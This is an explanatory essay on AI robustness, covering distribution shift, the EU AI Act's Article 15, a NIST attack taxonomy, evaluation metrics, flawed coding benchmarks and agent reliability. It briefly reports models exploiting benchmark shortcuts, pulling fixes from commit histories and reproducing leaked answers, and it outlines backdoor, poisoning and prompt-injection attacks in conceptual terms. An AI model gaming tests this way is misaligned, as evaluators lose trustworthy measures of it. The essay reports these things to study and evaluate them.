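# Technical robustness failures of AI systems: invalid data, model inaccuracy and cybersecurity weaknesses

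## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of learned models

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers (its parameters) that an algorithm has fitted to examples. The algorithm finds a rule that does well on those examples, so nobody writes down how a spam filter separates junk from ordinary mail or how a chatbot picks its next word. Developers then measure how often the rule goes wrong on other examples, and everyone who later uses the model relies on that measurement. Technical robustness concerns when it is safe to rely on it, since bad data, changed conditions and attackers can each make a good test result unreliable.

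### Fitting, testing and use

Take an invented but ordinary case. A hospital wants a score that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate within the next day. It has records of past admissions. Each record pairs some inputs (age, heart rate, the blood level of creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail) with a label stating whether that patient did deteriorate. A simple model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant into a total z, and turns the total into a probability:

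p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights and the constant are the parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values. A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty, which is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened and large when it gave a low one. The algorithm calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the average penalty, moves each one a little that way, and repeats until the penalty stops falling. The procedure is much the same for a large neural network, which has billions of parameters and more complex arithmetic, and for a language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text instead of a patient's next day.

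A model with enough parameters can memorise its training records, so a low penalty on them is little evidence that it will be accurate on new ones. Developers therefore keep some records out of training. *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard from CEN and CENELEC dated May 2026, defines training data as those used to fit the parameters, validation data as those used to tune the settings that training does not fit, and testing data as those used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. Validation and testing data need to be separate because a developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best test result has partly fitted the model to the test, so that result overstates the model's accuracy.

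Suppose the hospital sets aside 10,000 admissions for the test. Of these patients, 500 deteriorated, and the score flags 400 of them, along with 300 patients who stayed well. The 100 missed patients and 300 false alarms add up to 400 errors, so the error rate is 4% and the accuracy is 96%.

What does the 4% tell the hospital about next year's patients? Write P for the distribution from which the test records came: how often each kind of patient turns up, with which recorded values and which outcome. The model f has an error rate under P,

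R_P(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when the pair (x, y) comes from P,

and the 4% is an estimate of it from a sample. Next year's patients come from some distribution Q, and the hospital cares about R_Q(f). If Q is the same as P, the test has estimated the right quantity. If Q differs, the test result alone places no limit on R_Q(f). A model with a 4% error rate under P can have one of 40% under Q, provided Q contains many patients of a kind that P hardly contained.

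Using a model's test result to predict its later performance always requires assuming that the new data will come from the same distribution, P, as the test data. P depends on the patients, but also on the laboratory's instruments and reporting units, the clerks' habits in entering diagnoses, and the treatments doctors currently favour.

### One score, three kinds of failure

Accuracy is the degree to which a model's outputs are correct under the conditions of the test. Robustness is the degree to which the model stays accurate when its data contain errors or conditions change. Cybersecurity is the degree to which it stays accurate and protects confidential information when someone attacks the system. Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on data from the original distribution with its accuracy on perturbed data, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU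 Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes. The smaller the gap, the more robust the model. This measure applies to both accidents and attacks, because the perturbed data may come from a shifted distribution or contain deliberate manipulations.

In the hospital example, the creatinine weight is 0.01 per micromole per litre, the other terms add up to −2, and the score raises an alarm when p exceeds 0.5.

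A patient arrives with a normal creatinine of 80. The total is −1.2, which gives a probability of 0.23, so no alarm sounds. The patient then deteriorates from a blood clot that none of the inputs reflects. This failure is plain inaccuracy, because the model worked exactly as it did in the test, and the test had shown that it would miss some patients.

Another patient has failing kidneys and a creatinine of 300 micromoles per litre. The total should be 1.0 and the probability 0.73, which is enough to trigger an alarm. But the laboratory has started reporting creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, so the result is recorded as 3.4. The model processes this as 3.4 micromoles per litre, and the total drops to −1.97 and the probability to 0.12. Engineers call the value invalid data because it is in the wrong unit for the model, and the resulting error is a robustness failure.

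If nothing changes at the laboratory and an intruder in the records system instead changes the entry from 300 to 3.4, the arithmetic is identical, but the failure is one of cybersecurity.

Whatever the cause, ward staff see a patient with a low score who fell ill. Counting these misses can help them narrow down the cause. If the score still misses about 20% of the patients who deteriorate, as it did in the test, ordinary inaccuracy is enough to explain the misses. If it misses 50%, something has changed, and someone has to read the laboratory's change log and the records system's access log to find out whether the change was accidental or deliberate. Counting does not reveal an attack that alters a single record, because the monthly figures stay the same and the miss looks like an expected error.

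The cause matters because the remedies differ. A check on units would have caught the laboratory's change but would not have helped the patient with the clot. Retraining on recent records might repair the damage from a change of units, but it could make things worse if the intruder has been altering those records too. Conditions can also change without anyone making a mistake. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray machine, which can produce images that differ from those the model was tested on, even though every image is good. Such a difference between the test data and the data the model receives in use is called a distribution shift.

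### Attackers' goals, access and knowledge

A defence against attacks on an AI system must take the attacker's goal into account, or it will protect the wrong thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, can control and knows. It does not cover inaccuracy or other failures that occur without an adversary.

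The taxonomy lists three goals for attacks on predictive systems such as the hospital score. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service, for instance by sending the system inputs that take unusually long to process. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as a low score for a chosen patient. An attack on privacy obtains information the owner meant to keep secret, such as the model's parameters or the fact that a named person's record was in the training data, which may itself reveal an illness. In traditional computer security this goal falls under confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues follow their own field in calling it privacy, whether the secret concerns the model or the people in its data. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker gets round developers'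 restrictions on harmful uses.

The taxonomy lists six access capabilities, one of which (control over labels, or the lack of it) is a condition on the others. They apply in four places.

| Point of access | What the attacker can do | Attacks that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Insert or change training records, sometimes with their labels, or change the parameters | Data poisoning and model poisoning |
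| Input | Change what the deployed model receives | Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model errs |
| Output | Send queries and read the answers | Extraction of the model, inference about its training data |
| Software | Change the code of the learning algorithm or of a library it uses | Hidden behaviour built in during training |

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input, which the trained model then misclassifies. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and inputs.

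An attacker's knowledge of a model varies independently of their access to it. A white-box attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send queries through the same interface as any customer. Gray-box attackers lie in between; they may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. The white-box case seems unlikely for a hospital, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on very strong assumptions. Researchers study it because a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything, including the defence itself, should also withstand attackers who know less. Success against attackers who know little is only weak evidence that a defence would withstand better-informed ones.

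None of this establishes how much protection is possible. Much of modern cryptography has proofs of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences are used because they seem to work in practice.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024, nonetheless makes all three properties legal requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product already regulated by other EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a toy, or because it protects the safety of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The hospital's score would normally qualify as high-risk because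 it is a medical device.

The AI Act's *Article 15* requires such systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market under their own names, must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The hospital in the example would therefore receive instructions that state the 96% figure or a more suitable one. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

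On robustness, the article calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise within the system or in its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one means. It also singles out systems that keep learning after sale, because their outputs can affect their later training data. For example, the hospital score flags a patient with failing kidneys, the staff treat the patient early, and the patient recovers. The record now pairs high creatinine with a good outcome. A model that retrains on enough such records will learn that high creatinine is harmless and stop raising the alarms that led to early treatment. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding such loops.

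On cybersecurity, systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". It does not name prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read, but the phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" arguably covers it, and the list is not exhaustive.

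### Unclear terms and late standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues analysed the article clause by clause and found that several of its key terms lack a definition or a settled counterpart in machine learning. The Act does not define "robustness", a term new to EU legislation. Nor does it define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, although some variation in performance is unavoidable and someone has to decide how much is too much. The term "model flaws" has no counterpart in the research literature. The line between robustness and cybersecurity is also unstable. The AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness and deliberate acts as a matter of cybersecurity, but the older EU Cybersecurity Act counts both as cyber threats, and a certificate under that law can serve as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity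 part of Article 15.

Their point about metrics matters most in practice. Because robustness is usually a difference between two accuracies, a model may look more robust under one metric than under another. Suppose the change of units raises the hospital's missed patients from 100 to 250 in 10,000 and leaves the false alarms at 300. Accuracy falls only from 96% to 94.5%, but the share of deteriorating patients the score catches falls from 80% to 50%. Article 15 leaves the choice of metric to the provider, who could cite the accuracy figures as evidence of stability.

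Some of Nolte and colleagues' readings are open to doubt. They suggest that the Act demands more for robustness ("as resilient as possible") than for cybersecurity ("resilient") because accidental faults lie mostly within the provider's control. That reasoning fits a coding error better than the laboratory case, where the maker of the score may never hear that the laboratory has changed its units. They also argue that the law requires providers to assess each component separately and then aggregate the results. In the laboratory case each component passes, because the laboratory reports a correct value and the model computes correctly from the number it receives. The failure lies between them. Nolte and colleagues do mention that interdependencies are a difficulty, and they acknowledge that they had no empirical data on how compliance works out because the law was so new.

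Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing definitions. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and for electrical matters, to write them, originally by April 2025. The Commission checks each published standard against the Act and, if it passes, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard then gives a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider who follows it counts as complying unless someone shows otherwise.

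The work ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional shortcut that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it passes its public enquiry, with comments from the enquiry held over for the next version. The Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and does not settle what accuracy or robustness a system needs. The draft on those two subjects, prEN 18229-2, was open for comment at the Serbian standards institute ISS until 6 January 2026.

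The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went out for enquiry in May 2026. It sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the attacks named in Article 15, with a separate clause on generative models. It also covers organisational measures, which Nolte and colleagues had noted were missing from Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph. CEN and CENELEC acknowledge that eliminating every cybersecurity risk is impossible and that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The way the standards are developed has also drawn complaints. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

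The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, citing late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 to systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 to those covered by the product laws of Annex I. The amendment also adds to the AI Act a second route to compliance on cybersecurity, for high-risk systems that meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

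Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. In the hospital example, the change in the laboratory would not end the exemption, because the system's design stayed the same. A score first sold in early 2028 could still be sold without meeting Article 15 even after the conditions of its original test were out of date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

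## Measuring inaccuracy

A single error rate does not show which kinds of error a model makes. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people for a condition that 100 of them have. The test misses 10 of the 100 people with the condition and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 without it.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
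| Negative result | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. Accuracy is the share of all results that are right, here (90 + 855)/1,000 = 94.5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects, 90/100 = 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, 855/900 = 95%. Precision is the share of positive results that are right, 90/135 = 67%.

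So a third of the people who get a positive result are healthy, although the test is right 94.5% of the time. Healthy people outnumber the others nine to one, and 5% of the large group comes to half as many people as 90% of the small one. For a test with sensitivity s and specificity c, used where a share π of people have the condition,

precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

which means that precision changes with π even if the test itself stays the same.

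Accuracy is especially uninformative when one outcome is rare. A program that returned "negative" for everybody in the clinic would be 90% accurate and detect no one. The hospital's deterioration score was 96% accurate, but a score that never raised an alarm would have been 95% accurate, because 9,500 of the 10,000 patients stayed well. The score's sensitivity of 80% and precision of 57% (400 of 700 alarms) are much more informative. Deciding which of the two matters more requires a judgement about how bad a missed patient is compared with an unnecessary bedside visit.

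Most models output a number, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher number than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The clinic's test has only two possible results, so its area can be calculated by hand from the 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. The test ranks 90 × 855 = 76,950 of them correctly and ties on 12,600, which gives an area of 0.925.

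The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the prevalence π, so it does not reflect the fact that a third of the positives are false. It also depends only on the order of the model's predicted probabilities, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean is a matter of calibration. To measure it, an evaluator sorts N predictions into bins by stated confidence. For each bin b, which holds n_b predictions, the evaluator compares the average confidence c̄_b with the share ȳ_b that came true. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

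ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each stated probability c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A lower value is better for both. Suppose three versions of the clinic's test attach probabilities to their results. The first gives the frequencies in the table, 67% after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one. The second is overconfident and gives 95% after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one. The third is constant and gives everyone 10% regardless of the result.

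| Version | ECE | Brier score | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.040 | 0.925 |
| Overconfident | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.925 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |

Calibration error alone cannot distinguish the honest version from the constant one, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. It also depends on the bins, since overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. The ROC area is the same for the honest and overconfident versions. The Brier score ranks all three versions correctly.

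It does so because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to the event. Say the true probability is q and the forecaster states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The first term is zero only when p = q, so any exaggeration raises the expected penalty. The plain distance |p − y|, another plausible penalty, lacks this property. If q = 2/3, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.44, while one who claims certainty expects 0.33, so the rule rewards false confidence. Marking answers only as right or wrong has a similar defect, which matters when language models guess instead of admitting that they do not know.

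### Wrong answer keys

All these measures compare a model's outputs with an answer key, and the key can be wrong. Suppose a model is right about 96% of patients, but clerks recorded the wrong outcome for a random 3% of them. The model agrees with the records on 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 93.2% of patients, so its measured error rate is 6.8% instead of 4%. Even a flawless model would agree with the records on only 97% of patients. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

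*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets are wrong. For the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the estimate is at least 6%. The researchers used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and asked crowdworkers to check them. Correcting the labels could change which model scored higher, because larger networks had learned to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes.

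Tests of AI agents can go wrong in more ways. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or querying a database, and reading the result. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents on the full set and on the 26 sound tasks. The agents were more accurate on the sound tasks, as expected, and also better calibrated. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence can be marked as failing, which makes it look overconfident.

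Some benchmark errors are found only when agents are good enough to reach them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks ask an agent to rerun the code of a published paper and report a result. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as a file from an earlier run that already contained the answer. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to expose these problems. In this case the repairs did not overturn the main result, as the best agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected benchmark.

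### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair. Its fix must pass all of the hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI created the set in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to remove defective ones. Developers came to quote the score routinely when they released new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to stop as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

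The company had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one task from the code checker pylint requires diagrams that use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description does not mention, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for requirements missing from the description. A task from the algebra package sympy describes one bug, but the original repair fixed three and the tests cover all three.

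The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had struggled with. Still, 82 tasks are 16% of the 500, even if the 362 that OpenAI did not pick are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now carries the label "Flawed".

The other problem was leakage, since the bug reports and repairs are public and models train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so after receiving little more than a task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, another model checked the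 strongest cases for this.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the effects interact because a model that has memorized the original repair has also memorized the function name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model recalled in its written reasoning when the project had introduced the required parameter. OpenAI did not estimate how many points leakage adds. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the audit does not show whether 80.9% was too high or too low.

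OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but retracted the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. An individual's audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The two estimates may be compatible, because OpenAI's also counts tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70% from sound tasks, so at least ten points of the best models' 80.3% came from broken ones. Lax tests and copying could each explain some of those points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that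 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took the fixes from the projects' commit histories.

### Unrepresentative samples

Even if its answer key is correct and secret, a test covers only the tasks its makers included. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding benchmark intended to avoid the faults of earlier ones. Engineers wrote 100 new tasks for codebases they knew and kept 76 of the tasks private. Every grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the unchanged code. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it had to reject a patch that cheats.

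Vrdoljak and colleagues then ran seven models five times on each task. Rerunning the same 100 tasks moved a model's score by at most about ±1.9 points, whereas the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was ±3.3 to ±5.5 points. Published rankings that reflect only the variation between runs therefore look more certain than they are. Four of the models scored within 0.9 points of one another on another benchmark, DeepSWE, but were 34.8 points apart on this one. Some of that gap comes from different scoring, and some from selecting the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models. The top score of 67.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would succeed at ordinary engineering work. The researchers also discarded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, 55 of them for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although a user would have counted those runs as failures.

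A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Nadgir and colleagues found that the same version of GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks in one scaffold and 51.3% in another. Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, and SWE-bench scores rose significantly.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An AI agent can pass a task on one run and fail the same task on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers used. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next piece of text, did not remove the variation. Runs tended to diverge within the first few percent of their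 text, and small early differences grew into different strategies. Improvements of two or three points, which many papers report, can therefore be noise.

Suppose an agent has a 0.8 probability of completing a task, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, written pass@5, is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed, written pass^5, is 0.8⁵ = 33%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep one that works, while pass^5 suits an airline whose agent must handle the same refund request correctly every time.

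Rabanser and colleagues measure the steadiness of outcomes differently. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.8, consistency is 0.6² = 0.36. Two agents can both average 80% accuracy but differ in consistency. Suppose one always solves the same eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two, so its consistency is 1 and its pass^5 is 80%. The other has an 80% chance of solving each task, so its consistency is 0.36 and its pass^5 is 33%. Average accuracy does not distinguish the two agents, but the first agent's operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

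### Reliability against accuracy

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They divide the metrics into four groups modelled on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

| Group | Metrics | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Repeated runs of the same task |
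| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt | Accuracy before and after tool errors, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, ROC area, Brier score | Stated confidence and actual success |
| Safety | Compliance, harm | How often an agent breaks rules, and how badly |

The calibration error and the Brier score are each subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based score. Safety is excluded because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

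The experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models were tested as agents on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

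Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some lost accuracy when a request was reworded. Recent models were better calibrated. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

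In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.85. A task with four successes and one failure scores 0.36 for consistency, and one with a three-to-two split scores 0.04, so an average of 0.85 means that roughly 16–23% of the agent's tasks had mixed results. The agent's ROC area is 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its Brier-based score is 0.81, and it would have scored about 0.84 by stating 80% confidence every time.

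The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy needs care, however, because the two scales are hard to compare. Across the 15 agents, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 16.7% to 80%, but even a poor agent gets a high reliability score. The least accurate one has an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks. The six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate, so the figures do not show that accuracy and reliability are unrelated. They support the narrower finding that better agents still vary between runs and cannot identify their own failures.

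The consistency formula had to be corrected after the preprint was published. The original version overestimated the variance for any task with mixed results. This made the score negative, and the software set it to zero, so an agent that succeeded four times in five got the same score as one that succeeded three times in five. Four readers noticed the error. The corrected formula describes the observed runs well, but with only five runs it overstates the consistency of erratic agents. A task on which the agent has exactly even odds of success should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

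### Objections and newer models

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, though they accept that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. There is some evidence that consistency comes with accuracy. When Nadgir and colleagues applied four of the reliability metrics to five agents on CORE-Bench, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents were poor at predicting their own success. They succeeded in 93% of runs while stating an average confidence of 32.1%, and none was clearly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On τ-bench, agents were usually overconfident, so the direction of miscalibration can change with the task and with how the evaluator asks about confidence.

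On harder tasks, too, accuracy and consistency can differ. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 of the 100 tasks, and GPT on 36. But GPT earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude on 9. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of the seven models but the most erratic results on individual tasks, because its gains on some tasks offset its losses on others. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, found something similar on 20 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 11, 13 and 13 of them in three rounds, but it solved only 8 of them in all three.

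Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas each time is consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the case for a single overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts their measures but does not combine them. Instead, it calls for a minimum result on each measure, fixed before the runs begin.

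Calculating pass^k by multiplying 0.8 by itself five times is also valid only if the attempts are independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) warns against multiplying the success rates of agents that work together unless evidence supports independence, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Counting the results of repeated runs directly avoids this assumption. *ClawProBench* (2026) did so for 37 entries on 68 workplace-style scenarios. On average, an agent succeeded at least once in 66% of scenarios and in all three trials in 29%, so in more than a third of scenarios the outcome depended on the run.

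Repeating a task cannot show whether the agent earned its pass. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) therefore checked recorded scores on 108 professional tasks. For each pass, they reran the grader, traced where the answer came from, compared the agent's closing report with the actual result, and repeated the task five times. Depending on the agent, 18–46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and failure across repeat runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four checks. Some of the other 65 were probably genuine, because a pass also counts as untrusted if the grader cannot be rerun offline.

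## Upper bounds on the error rate

A model that makes 20 errors in 1,000 test cases has a measured error rate of 2%. Its true error rate under the test distribution P, R_P(f), could be higher, because the test cases may have been easier than average by chance. Statistical methods can give an upper bound on the true rate if the test cases are independent draws from P and nobody used them to build or choose the model.

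Wassily Hoeffding published the simplest limit of this kind in 1963. Write ê for the observed error rate in n trials. The probability that ê falls short of the true rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this expression equal to a small number d and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − d:

R_P(f) ≤ ê + √(ln(1/d) / (2n))

For n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the true rate is at most 5.9% with 95% confidence. The 95% refers to the procedure, which over many such tests will give a bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty.

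The exact binomial bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934, is tighter. For any supposed true rate p, the probability of seeing at most k errors in n trials is

Σ_{i=0..k} C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials go wrong. The bound is the largest p for which this probability is still at least d. For 20 errors in 1,000 it is 2.9%, since a model with a true rate of 2.9% would do this well in only about one test in twenty.

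| Errors in 1,000 trials | Observed rate | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 2% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 50% | 53.9% | 52.6% |

Hoeffding's margin is the same in every row because it must cover the worst case, an error rate near 50%, where results vary most from test to test. Results vary much less at 2%, and the exact binomial calculation takes this into account. Hoeffding's formula is still useful because it works for any score with a fixed range, such as partial credit between 0 and 1, while the binomial calculation only works for answers marked right or wrong.

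Both bounds become invalid if a developer tests fifty versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases and reports only the best result. The developer can correct for this by allowing each version's bound to fail with probability at most d/50, so that the chance of any failing is at most d. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 3.9 to 5.9 points. The increase is modest because the margin depends on the number of versions only through its logarithm.

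### The rule of three

When a test produces no errors at all, the exact bound takes a simple form. A model with true error rate p gets n cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to d gives

p = 1 − d^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/d) / n

For d = 0.05, ln(1/d) is 2.996, so a model that makes no errors in n trials could still have an error rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. After a thousand correct answers, the error rate could still be as high as three per thousand, and showing that a model errs less than once in a million cases takes three million trials without an error.

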